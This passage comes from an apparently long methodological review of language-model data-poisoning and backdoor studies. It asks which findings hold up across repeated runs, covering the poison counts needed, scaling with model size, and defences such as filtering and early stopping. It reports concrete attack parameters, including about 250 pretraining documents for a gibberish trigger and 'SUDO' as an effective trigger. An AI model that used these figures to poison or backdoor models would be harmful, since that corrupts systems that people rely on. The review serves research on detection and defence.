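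After one run, the uncertainty about any one configuration is still 15 points, however many other configurations the team tries. The team can't measure this uncertainty from single runs alone, because differences between the results reflect both real differences between configurations and chance. To separate the two, it would have to repeat some configurations or assume a particular pattern, such as a straight-line trend, and treat departures from it as noise.

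Fu and colleagues trained 22 models to mention each of four subjects when a trigger was present, and measured how much more often each subject came up than in a clean model's answers. The average increase was 35 points for immigration and 16 points for Tesla. Treating each model as one observation gives a 95% interval of 7 to 32 points for the difference between these two averages. The interval includes random variation in training because that variation affects every model's result.

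The 22 models are not fully independent, since several belong to the same families. They also seem to have been trained on the same set of poisoned examples for each subject. The comparison therefore supports the claim that these immigration examples worked better on average than these Tesla examples, but other examples about the same two subjects might give a different gap.

Claims about individual models are much weaker. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reversed the pattern, with an increase of 66 points for Tesla and 19 for immigration. That may be a real property of the model or the result of an unusual run. The immigration result also affects the comparison between model sizes. Averaged over the four subjects, attack success fell from 78 points in the 14-billion-parameter version to 54 in the 32-billion one, and immigration alone accounts for 15 of those 24 points.

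Averaging also does not remove luck that all the runs share. In *PoisonForge*, mentioning a fixed term five times in each poisoned example raised the average ASR from 26.0% to 57.7%. Each figure is an average of 48 runs, covering 12 models and four kinds of content. If the standard deviation between runs is 8.8 points and luck is independent in each run, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points. But the 12 models probably trained on the same ten poisoned examples in each case. If the luck of that draw affects all 12 equally, each average contains only four independent draws, and the standard error is 6.2 points. The difference of 31.7 points is still five times as large, so the main conclusion holds even under that pessimistic assumption.

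For two individual configurations in the same benchmark, an 8.8-point standard deviation gives a 95% margin of about ±24 points on the difference between their ASRs. Picking the configuration with the highest score adds an upward bias. If 16 configurations were equally vulnerable, the highest single-run result would exceed the true ASR by about 16 points on average, or 9 points if the standard deviation is 5.1. The real configurations differ a lot, so the bias in the published maximum scores is probably smaller, but readers can't correct for it from a table of single runs.

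*Localize-and-Detect* used breadth more carefully in its 72-model experiment. Before seeing any results, the researchers required at least four of the nine versions of the attack to reach an ASR of 60% with the first seed at the larger poison count. The successes also had to cover at least two tasks and two forms of planted content. Five versions succeeded, and they met both requirements for variety. This rule does not depend on any particular version working, but all nine versions shared a seed, and with the other seed only four succeeded, the minimum required. The researchers also noted that the experiment covered only one model family, one set of poisoned data and two seeds.

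## Which claims about how much poison is needed survive repetition?

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, and repeated training runs support that claim well. The evidence that larger models are easier to poison is weaker, and the evidence that the effect of poison follows a particular formula is weaker still. No study has established a number of poisoned examples that works for every attack.

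### A near-constant number of documents

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data described the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of that text. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to write far more poison for them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, whose experiments on placement and learning rate came up earlier, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

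They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, which gave 24 configurations. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

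The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. To measure its effect, the team generated text from 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 50 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

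| Poisoned documents | Runs | Successful runs | 95% interval for the success rate, all runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 0 | 0% to 14% |
| 250 | 24 | 24 | 86% to 100% |
| 500 | 24 | 24 | 86% to 100% |

The pooled intervals are based on the assumption that all 24 runs at a given poison count are equally likely to succeed, whatever the model and dataset, which is close to the hypothesis being tested. For any one of the eight combinations of model and dataset, three successes in three runs give a lower limit of only 29%. A combination with a true success rate of 70% would still succeed in all three runs about a third of the time.

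The difference between 100 and 250 documents is clearly real. If the extra 150 documents had no effect, 48 runs would split this cleanly about once in 32 trillion tries. The required number seems to have been between 100 and 250 in all eight combinations, so it varied by a factor of 2.5 at most, while the amount of training text varied 43-fold, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Three runs per configuration are more than enough to rule out a requirement that grows in proportion to the data.

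Smaller differences are still possible. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts of how the backdoor developed during training. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity began to rise after about 45% of training for the 2-billion-parameter model, 55% to 60% for the two largest and 75% for the smallest. The poison was scattered at random, so by then the models had been trained on roughly 110, 145 and 190 of these documents, respectively. The smallest model also ended with a smaller increase in perplexity, about 240 compared with 400 to 520 for the others. With 500 documents, the four curves overlapped.

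These differences would be far larger if poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data. The largest model trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, so if the smallest needed 190 poisoned documents, the largest would have needed more than 4,000.

In most of these comparisons, model size and dataset size grew together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the diluting effect of extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data held model size constant, and the models learned the backdoor after similar numbers of poisoned documents, but these runs cover only a fourfold range of data. The study therefore supports a near-constant number of poisoned documents for models trained with the usual ratio of data to model size. It is weaker evidence about small models trained on far more text.

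The team does not say whether each seed also drew new poisoned documents. Using the same set in every run would probably matter little, because each document contained hundreds of random tokens and one set of 250 is unlikely to differ much from another.

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the 72-model experiment. The related studies from 2026 test other attacks or other kinds of harm.

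### Why overlapping ranges do not prove equality

The bands in the team's charts run from the lowest to the highest result of three runs. Where the bands for two model sizes overlap, the study did not detect a difference. There may be none, or three runs may have been too few to show it.

An equivalence test can provide positive evidence that two results are close. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and call the results equivalent only if the whole interval is inside the margin. They use a 90% interval because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether the difference is below the upper margin, and the other tests whether it is above the lower one.

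Suppose researchers record how many poisoned documents each model has seen when the backdoor first works, and this number has a standard deviation of 30 between runs. They choose an equivalence margin of 50 documents. With three runs for each of two model sizes, the 90% interval is the measured difference ± 52 documents, so even a measured difference of zero would fail the test. A measured difference of 40 would give an interval from −12 to 92, which is compatible with both no difference and a large one. With ten runs per size, the interval narrows to ± 23, and any measured difference up to 26 documents would pass.

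### Constant counts in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models. They trained five copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each data point and increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The relationship between ASR and the number of poisoned examples barely changed. But the added examples were all harmless instructions, and the number of refusals of harmful requests always matched the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer added many more refusals.

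The evidence from GPT-3.5-turbo is thinner. With the German-language backdoor, ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The two smaller sets had two or three runs per point. For the largest set, the team ran the points at 40, 50 and 60 poisoned examples twice and every other point once, because of the cost. (A chart caption in the paper gives five runs per point, which conflicts with this account.)

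One to three runs per point cannot show whether the three thresholds are equal, though it makes sense to concentrate runs where results vary, since those points determine the threshold. With a range of 50 to 90, the thresholds could differ by a factor of almost two. That is still very little for a hundredfold increase in data, so the broad claim holds in fine-tuning as well.

### What the fitted equations add

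The same team looked for formulas linking ASR to the poison count β and the size of the training set *n*. They used symbolic regression, in which software tries many combinations of arithmetic operations and keeps simple ones that fit well. It produced three equations:

Llama: ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

GPT-3.5-turbo: ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

Pythia: ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

In the GPT-3.5-turbo equation, 0.9^β gets closer to zero as the poison count grows. Any positive number raised to a power near zero is near 1, so ASR climbs towards 100%. Solving for the count needed to reach a given ASR, *A*, gives

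β = ln(ln(*n*/2) / ln(1/*A*)) / ln(1/0.9).

The size of the training set appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. For an ASR of 80%, the equation gives 32 when *n* is 1,000 and 37 when *n* is 100,000.

The three equations miss the data by an average of one percentage point or less. This small error can't confirm the result, because the team accepted only equations with an average error below about one point. Many of the measured ASRs were also probably close to 0% or 100%, where almost any S-shaped curve fits well.

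Other formulas fit equally well but give different answers outside the tested range. A power law in which β grows in proportion to *n*^0.033 matches the GPT-3.5-turbo equation at 1,000 and 100,000 examples and differs from it by half an example at 10,000. For a trillion examples, the published equation gives 46 poisoned examples and the power law gives 63. Souly and colleagues caution that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations could produce a different equation.

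The published equations are also unreliable within the tested range. The GPT-3.5-turbo equation gives 32 to 37 examples for an ASR of 80%, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. Rounding may be responsible, because the equation's 0.9 could be any value from 0.85, which gives 20 to 24 examples, to 0.95, which gives 65 to 76. The Llama equation cannot give an ASR above 86%, but the team measured 96% in a model trained with 100 poisoned examples. The Pythia equation gives an ASR of 90% when β is 4, which matches the experiment only if β counts batches of 1,024 poisoned examples. The paper defines β as the number of examples.

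The equations summarize how weakly the required count depended on dataset size, but they are not suitable for calculating how much poison a new attack would need.

### A fixed percentage of the data

The main source for percentages is *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that studied triggers written by the model itself. The team trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and poisoned 0.1% of the data. They tried four attacks, meant to make a model write gibberish, reveal its instructions, comply with harmful requests, or favour a particular product or false fact. After further training to turn the models into chatbots, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect. Poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough for the gibberish attack.

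The paper lists 105 saved models, from seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training. That implies one pretraining run for each of the 35 combinations of setting and size. The gibberish attack worked at all five sizes, so one lucky run can't explain its success, but the results give little indication of how much any single figure would change with another seed.

More importantly, the experiment cannot show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens matters, because all the models trained on 100 billion tokens. A poisoning rate of 0.1% was therefore always 100 million tokens, and 0.001% was always 1 million.

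The two studies of gibberish backdoors roughly agree when the poison is measured in tokens. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found a clear effect with 1 million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In the later experiment, attacks with 100 poisoned documents (about 168,000 tokens) failed, while attacks with 250 (about 420,000 tokens) succeeded. Those 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model trained on the usual amount of text and 0.00016% for the largest. The agreement is only approximate because the two teams used different poisoned documents and Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested their models after chatbot training.

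The percentage of training data that is poisoned may matter more when an attack has no trigger. Ordinary text almost never contains an attacker's trigger, so little of it contradicts the backdoor. But if the attacker wants a model to prefer one company to another, ordinary text about both companies counteracts the poison, and more of it should weaken the effect. No study has compared the two kinds of attack directly.

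*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined an attack of this second kind. In its experiments, comments promoting one member of a pair made up a fixed share of the pretraining tokens, and the outcome measured was how often the model preferred that member. The effect was roughly the same for models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, especially at the higher poison rates. This supports a percentage rule only if the larger models also train on more text, since otherwise the same percentage is the same count.

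Clean data can also strengthen the effect of poison. In fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean number sequences strengthened the effect, measured by how often the model answered in German. Mixing general instruction data into the number sequences lowered the rate of German answers, and replacing the sequences entirely with instruction data reduced it to 0%. The tests of dataset size and batch size had two or three runs per setting, so the exact rates are uncertain. A count or percentage of poisoned examples does not reflect what the clean data contain, which determined whether the attack worked in these experiments.

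The claim that attackers need a fixed percentage therefore fails for simple backdoors with triggers. For attacks without a trigger, it remains untested.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Wan and colleagues found opposite effects of model size in their two attacks. In the "James Bond" classification attack, with 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the 770-million-parameter one. Its error rate was already close to 100%, so the 11-billion-parameter model could not do much worse. In the attack on arbitrary tasks, the trigger lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points and the largest model's by only 25.0.

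Neither trend with model size was tested with repeated runs at every size. The 11.9-point gap in the second attack is larger than the run-to-run spread for 36 poisoned tasks (about 3 points) but smaller than the spread for 18 (about 35 points). The trends may be real, but three sizes of one model are not enough to establish a general rule.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 23 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. One dataset trained models to answer harmful questions, one trained them to show political bias, and one planted a backdoor that made them produce insecure code. They measured how far each model's score for the unwanted behaviour rose above its score before fine-tuning.

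The methods section describes no repeated runs, so the study relies on breadth. With four poison rates above zero, the 23 models give 92 results per dataset. Bowen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the rise in score against the logarithm of model size, with adjustments for the poison rate and the model series:

| Dataset | Rise in score per unit of log size | Standard error | Published p-value |
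|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher on harmful questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a moderate effect. The only true backdoor among the three showed no statistically significant trend.

The p-values may also be too small, because models in the same series are not independent. According to the caption of the results table, the standard errors allow for this by grouping models by series, but according to the text, they are grouped by model. With only eight series, a *t* distribution with seven degrees of freedom is safer than the normal distribution for calculating the p-values. It would raise them to between 0.01 and 0.02 for harmful questions and to about 0.06 for political bias.

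One series, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less affected. Because Bowen and colleagues singled it out after seeing the results, they corrected for selection by pulling its estimate towards the average of the other series. After five passes through the data, the corrected probability of a reversed trend was 96% for harmful questions, more than 99.9% for political bias and 64% for the code backdoor. They point out that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable. Without repeated runs of that model, it is hard to know whether the cause was its design or unlucky training runs.

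Fu and colleagues provide another test, using two attacks on preference learning. Content injection plants mentions of a chosen subject in a model's answers, and alignment deterioration makes the answers worse, for example less helpful or less truthful. The table compares the smallest and largest versions they tested in each of six model series.

| Series | Sizes compared (billions of parameters) | Content injection (points) | Alignment deterioration (points) |
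|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 and 32 | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4 and 14 | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 and 9 | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 and 9 | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |

Content injection worked better on the larger model in three series and worse in the other three. Alignment deterioration worked better on the larger model in all six, including Gemma 2. If size had no effect, all six series would agree in direction about 3% of the time. But the score is the drop in answer quality compared with an unpoisoned model, so a less worrying possibility is that larger models simply start with better answers and have more quality to lose.

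The pretraining studies show no consistent pattern either. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable only to the attack that reveals a model's instructions. In the propaganda experiments, later fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference from larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

Larger models are therefore easier to poison with some attacks but not with others. None of these studies included enough repeated runs at each model size to explain the exceptions.

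### Does the effect grow with the logarithm of the poison rate?

Fu and colleagues report a "log-linear relationship" between the poison rate and the effect of content injection. This is easy to read as a claim that the effect grows with the logarithm of the rate. In that case each tenfold increase would add the same amount, and the first few poisoned examples would matter most. Their equations describe nearly the opposite. They have the form

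log *f* = *a* + *br*,

where *f* is how often the model mentions the planted subject and *r* is the poison rate. Rearranged, this is *f* = e^*a* × e^(*br*), so the frequency grows exponentially with the rate and the last examples matter most.

For Microsoft's Phi-2 and the subject Tesla, *a* is −7.22 and *b* is 93.94. The equation gives a frequency of 0.07% with no poison, 0.08% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 1.2% at 3% and 8.0% at 5%. Under this equation, a minimal amount of poison has almost no effect, whereas Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount can change a model's behaviour substantially.

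Fu and colleagues fitted six equations, for three models and two subjects. R², the share of the variation in the data that an equation accounts for, ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. Despite these high values, some of the equations predict badly. For Llama 3 and the subject Trump, the predicted frequency passes 100% at a poison rate of about 2.7%, well within the tested range, which went up to 5%. For Qwen 1.5 and Tesla, R² is 0.97, but the predicted frequency at a 3% poison rate is 6.5%, while the main benchmark showed an increase of 64.8 points at that rate. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

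An exponential curve cannot hold over the whole range, because a frequency can't exceed 100%. An S-shaped curve could explain why different studies find different patterns. It looks exponential near the bottom, can look like a straight line against the logarithm of the rate in the middle, and is flat at the top. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% shifted the smallest model's preferences by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 points. The first tenfold increase added 6.5 points and the second added 9.1, which is much closer to a logarithmic pattern than to a proportional or exponential one.

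Damage to a model's general quality seems to follow yet another pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison raised a model's perplexity on clean text, where higher perplexity means worse predictions. They planted no backdoor and used higher poison rates than most attack studies. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law,

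Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*,

where ε is the poison rate and *C* and *a* are fitted numbers. Both changed with model size and with the length of training.

Halder and colleagues proved that *a* should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate near the best solution for clean data. Doubling a small amount of poison would then quadruple the damage. Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, so something in real training must break the smoothness. They suggest the cause is rare, extreme examples, and they built a simplified regression model with such examples in which they could calculate the exponent exactly.

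Even in that simplified model, the exponent depends on how much data there is and how rare extreme examples are. Let *q* describe that rarity, with larger values meaning rarer. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) if the number of parameters stays in proportion to the number of examples, and 2 − 2/*q* if the data are far more plentiful. When *q* is 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so halving the poison reduces the damage by 34% in the first case and 60% in the second. A curve fitted to one set of training runs may therefore predict another poorly, even for the same kind of poison.

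More poison usually does have a larger effect. No particular formula for that growth has survived a test with repeated runs.

### Why 250 is not a general threshold

The number of poisoned examples needed varies enormously from one attack to another:

| Intended behaviour | Source | Poison used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | 250 documents in pretraining | Success in all 24 runs |
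| Answers in German after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | 50 to 90 examples in fine-tuning | ASR above 80% |
| Positive label, with false labels in the poison | Wan and colleagues | 100 examples in instruction tuning | 92.8% of test texts mislabelled |
| Positive label, with only true labels in the poison | Wan and colleagues | 400 examples in instruction tuning | 77.6% of test texts mislabelled |
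| Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | Zhang, Rando and colleagues | 100 million tokens in pretraining | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The last attack used more than 200 times as many poisoned tokens as the 250 gibberish documents contained, and still failed. The models learned to react to the trigger, but they often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that a coherent harmful answer takes more examples to learn than gibberish. Their models had also trained on relatively little text, so a more capable model might have learned the behaviour from the same poison.

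Small numbers of poisoned examples often fail, too. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues used 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples for each of the 108 models in the main set, and 53 of those models reached an ASR of 60%. This is good evidence that a few dozen examples can be enough, but with one run per configuration, it doesn't establish a threshold for any one attack.

The choice of trigger can matter more than the amount of poison. Fu and colleagues repeated one attack on Llama 3 with eight different triggers, poisoning 3% of the data each time. Mentions of Tesla rose by 5.6 points with "What do you think?" as the trigger and by 96.6 points with "SUDO". These are single runs, but run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain a difference of 91 points. The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments showed that the learning rate matters too.

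Finally, the number of poisoned documents needed depends on what counts as a successful attack. In the pretraining experiment, 250 documents raised average perplexity by more than 200, so a cut-off of 100 or 150 would probably have led to the same conclusion as the team's cut-off of 50. With a cut-off of 300, the attack on the smallest model would have failed with 250 documents and succeeded with 500, and the number needed would have seemed to depend on model size.

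## Which claims about defences survive repetition?

The best-supported claim about defences is that further training on clean data weakens a backdoor but may not remove it. The results for early stopping and for successful data filtering come from experiments with no reported repeats. Safety training has removed some backdoors but not others. Chance affects a defence result twice, first in whether the attack takes hold in a particular run and then in whether the defence works on the resulting model.

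### Two layers of chance

Suppose an attack succeeds in half of all runs without a defence. A team trains one model with a defence and measures an ASR of 2%. The defence may have stopped the backdoor, or the attack might have failed in that run even without the defence.

Let *a* be the share of undefended runs in which the attack takes hold, and *d* the share of those backdoors that the defence stops. If the defence never creates a backdoor, the share of defended runs with a low ASR is

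P(low ASR) = (1 − *a*) + *a* × *d*.

When *a* is 50%, a useless defence gives a low ASR half the time and a perfect one always does, so one low result is only twice as likely if the defence is perfect. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of a perfect defence at 67%.

More defended runs help only if the team knows *a*, the chance that an undefended run produces a working backdoor. If a defence has no effect, five defended runs will all lack a working backdoor 3% of the time when *a* is 50%, but 17% of the time when *a* is 30%. The team therefore needs undefended runs as well. If five of ten undefended runs and none of ten defended runs have a working backdoor, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03.

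Tools that detect poisoned models face the same problem. In the main set of 108 poisoned models in *Localize-and-Detect*, 53 reached an attack success rate of 60%. A detector that flagged only those 53 would seem to miss about half of the poisoned models, even though the attack was weak in every model it missed. Sun and colleagues therefore compared their detector's scores with attack success. They also ran the detector on clean models to count false alarms.

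### Testing the same model before and after

Some defences change a finished model, for example by training it further. Researchers can separate the two layers for these defences by training several poisoned models, measuring each one's ASR and applying the defence only to those with a working backdoor. The share of models with a working backdoor is an estimate of *a*, and the share of those backdoors that the defence removes is an estimate of *d*. If *a* is 50%, researchers need to train about 20 poisoned models to get ten working backdoors.

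Comparing each model with itself before and after a defence also removes much of the noise. In an invented example, three models have ASRs of 90%, 70% and 50% before a defence and 60%, 42% and 18% after it. The drops are 30, 28 and 32 points, averaging 30 with a 95% *t* interval of ±5 points. If the same six figures came from three defended models and three unrelated undefended ones, the interval would be ±47 points. Pairing narrows the interval whenever models with strong backdoors before the defence tend to keep stronger ones after it than models with weak backdoors.

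Choosing models by their measured ASR introduces a small bias. Some will have scored high partly because the test prompts happened to suit the attack, and their scores would fall on new prompts even without a defence. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the models with one set of prompts and measuring the change with another. Applying the defence to the same model with several seeds would show how much of the variation comes from the defence itself.

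*TARE* came close to this design by applying two defences to eight separately poisoned models. Each defence succeeded on seven of them, so the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for each success rate runs from 47% to nearly 100%.

Filtering changes the training data, so the developer has to train a new model and can't compare the same model before and after. The new model can differ from the old one by chance alone. The right controls are models retrained without the filter, preferably after discarding the same number of examples at random. Both the filtered and control models need several training runs, because a single run may be unusual.

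### Ten repeats of image defences

Abad and colleagues, who reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, also showed how much a defence's results can change when an experiment is repeated. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. The BadNets attack, which uses a small patch of pixels as the trigger, poisoned 0.5% of the training images. They ran ten independent trials of each defence.

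Clean accuracy was stable for most of the defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A single run of one of those defences could have given a much better or worse result than its average. Abad and colleagues show the spreads only in a chart, so there are no standard deviations to compare with those from language models.

Failed attacks probably explain little of this variation. Without a defence, the same attack on the same network and images had an average ASR of 97.4%. If that figure gives equal weight to the four poison rates in the study, the average at 0.5% must have been at least 89.6%. Most of the variation would then come from the defences or from how they interact with a particular model. The paper does not specify whether each trial started from a newly poisoned model, so readers cannot tell which.

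Variation of this size makes close rankings unreliable. On CIFAR-100, the defence NAD had a lower ASR, averaged over attacks and networks, than the defence PDB at three of the four poison rates, by 1.5 to 3.5 points. At the highest rate, PDB's average was lower by 4.3 points. For another defence, CBD, the average ASR was 30.4%, 46.0%, 13.2% and 37.8% as the poison rate rose. This pattern has no obvious explanation, and much of it may be due to chance.

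Some defences also damage the model so badly that ASR no longer shows whether a backdoor works. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, NAD reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing. The average ASR was 50% even for models trained without poison. Those models had no backdoor, so the figure probably reflects broken models that put nearly every image in the same class. A defence test therefore needs an unpoisoned control and should measure clean accuracy as well as ASR.

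All of these models classify images. The results are a reason to repeat defence tests on language models, but they don't show how much the outcomes of those tests would vary.

### Filtering the training data

Wan and colleagues tried to filter out the poison in their "James Bond" classification attack. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes through data that included 100 poisoned examples with false labels, then ranked all the training examples by loss, highest first. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the given answer. A false label is hard to predict until the model has learned the attack, so poisoned examples should rank near the top.

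Discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poison. The training set had about 5,000 examples, so the filter removed roughly 265 clean examples along with 50 poisoned ones. A model retrained on the remaining data mislabelled 35.2% of the test texts that mentioned James Bond, compared with 92.8% without the filter. Its accuracy on ordinary validation data was 3.0% lower.

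The filter depended heavily on when they measured the loss:

| Model used to rank the examples | Data discarded to remove half of the poison |
|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two passes | 6.3% |
| After six passes | 53.2% |

Discarding half of the data at random would remove half of the poison on average, so after six passes the filter was slightly worse than random. By then the model had learned the poisoned examples well enough to give them a low loss. Wan and colleagues could see that two passes worked best because they knew which examples were poisoned. A real defender would have to choose the number of passes without that information, and the best number might also differ between runs.

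The paper reports no repeats of the filtering experiment. If the standard deviation between runs were 15 points, the fall of 57.6 points between two single runs would have a 95% margin of about ±42 points. Some of the fall is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The filter also left 50 of the 100 poisoned examples in the data, and 50 can be enough for other attacks. A useful control would have been to train several models with 50 of the 100 chosen at random. This would show whether the filter had removed the most harmful examples or had only halved their number.

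A much larger test of filtering had the opposite result. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data whose answers looked ordinary but gave the trained model a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They trained four models on data for each of four targets under each of six treatments of the data, for 96 runs in total. ASR was the share of 50 questions, such as requests to name a favourite country, for which the model chose the target.

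The "oracle" filters used information that no real defender would have. The word filter could compare the suspect data with a clean version, and the judge, a language model, had a full description of the attack. Every example in these datasets was poisoned.

| Treatment of the data | Poison removed | Mean ASR over 16 runs (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 10% | 55.7 | 21 |
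| Word-frequency filter | 4.1% to 5.1% | 51.6 | 26 |
| Oracle word-frequency filter | 4.3% to 5.4% | 52.8 | 23 |
| Language-model judge | 0.1% to 1.2% | 53.3 | 22 |
| Oracle language-model judge | 1.4% to 5.8% | 47.7 | 22 |
| Paraphrasing every answer | None, but all rewritten | 35.9 | 17 |

In 32 control runs on clean data, the mean ASR was 0.25%, so none of these treatments came close to stopping the attack on average. The filters' failure is explained by the second column, where random removal discarded more of the poison than any of the four filters did. Luck in training can't affect these figures, because researchers can count the removed examples without training a model.

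These 16 runs each used a different combination of model, target and treatment. Draganov and colleagues ran each combination only once because they could not afford five runs of each. The standard deviations therefore reflect both real differences between models and targets and random variation in training.

Matching the runs by model and target removes some of that variation. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the published results give eight matched pairs for each treatment. Compared with random removal, the oracle judge lowered ASR by an average of 7 points, with a 95% interval of ±7. Treating the same 16 results as unmatched would widen the interval to ±18 points. Paraphrasing lowered ASR in seven of the eight pairs, by an average of 22.5 points with an interval of ±18, so it probably does weaken the attack. In the eighth pair, ASR rose from 36% to 52%, so a team with only that pair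 could have concluded that paraphrasing strengthens the attack.

Another filter seemed to stop one attack completely. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison and used it to clean the data for GPT-4.1 mini. After filtering, the attack success rate was 34%, 56% and 36% for three of the targets but 0% for the fourth, Joseph Stalin. The classifier was best at recognising the Stalin data, so the result may be genuine. But it comes from one run, and the study had no control that removed an equal number of examples at random.

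Filtering can therefore help when poisoned examples stand out, as those with false labels do early in training, but the size of the benefit in Wan and colleagues' test is unconfirmed. There is much stronger evidence that the filters in *Phantom Transfer* failed, although that result applies to one kind of poison, which was designed to be hard to find.

### Stopping training early

Wan and colleagues also noticed that their models learned the ordinary task faster than the attack. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 21.4% of the test texts containing the trigger after two passes through the data, and 92.8% after ten. Stopping at two passes reduced validation accuracy by 4.5%.

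This defence is easy to test in pairs, because the same run passes through both the early stopping point and the later one. Wan and colleagues tracked the attack's success over the course of training, so an unlucky initialisation or choice of poison probably doesn't explain the difference. The timing of the rise is less certain. Most of it occurred between the third and sixth passes in their models, and larger models needed less training to reach the same error rate. If the rise began a pass or two earlier in another run, stopping after two passes might give much less protection. Repeated runs would show how much the timing varies, but the paper mentions none for this defence.

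They also kept all ten passes but cut the learning rate to a tenth. The error rate on triggered texts was 29.9%, and validation accuracy fell by 8.0%. This required training a separate model, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The direction of the effect agrees with the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, in which a lower learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack.

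If gentler training only raises the amount of poison needed, an attacker can respond by adding more. Early stopping could therefore plausibly make an attack harder, but the 21.4% figure applies to only one poison count and has no reported repeats.

### Further training on clean data

A developer can also continue training a poisoned model on clean data. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia-6.9B with the backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They planted it using three mixtures of poisoned and clean data, which differed in how often poisoned batches occurred and how much poisoned data those batches contained. Once ASR was close to 100% with every mixture, they trained the models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps.

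ASR fell with all three mixtures, but at different rates. With one mixture it fell faster at first than with another, but was higher than with the other after 3,000 steps, so which of the two had the lower ASR depended on when the team measured it. Souly and colleagues drew no general conclusion about which mixtures produce lasting backdoors, because they had only three to compare. That caution is justified, since a second run of the same mixture might have followed a different curve.

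In another experiment, the team planted the backdoor with five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then finished pretraining on clean data. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, each doubling of clean training removes about the same number of percentage points, so the last part of a backdoor takes far longer to remove than the first. The learning rate is very low at the end of pretraining, which may also have limited how much the clean data could change the model.

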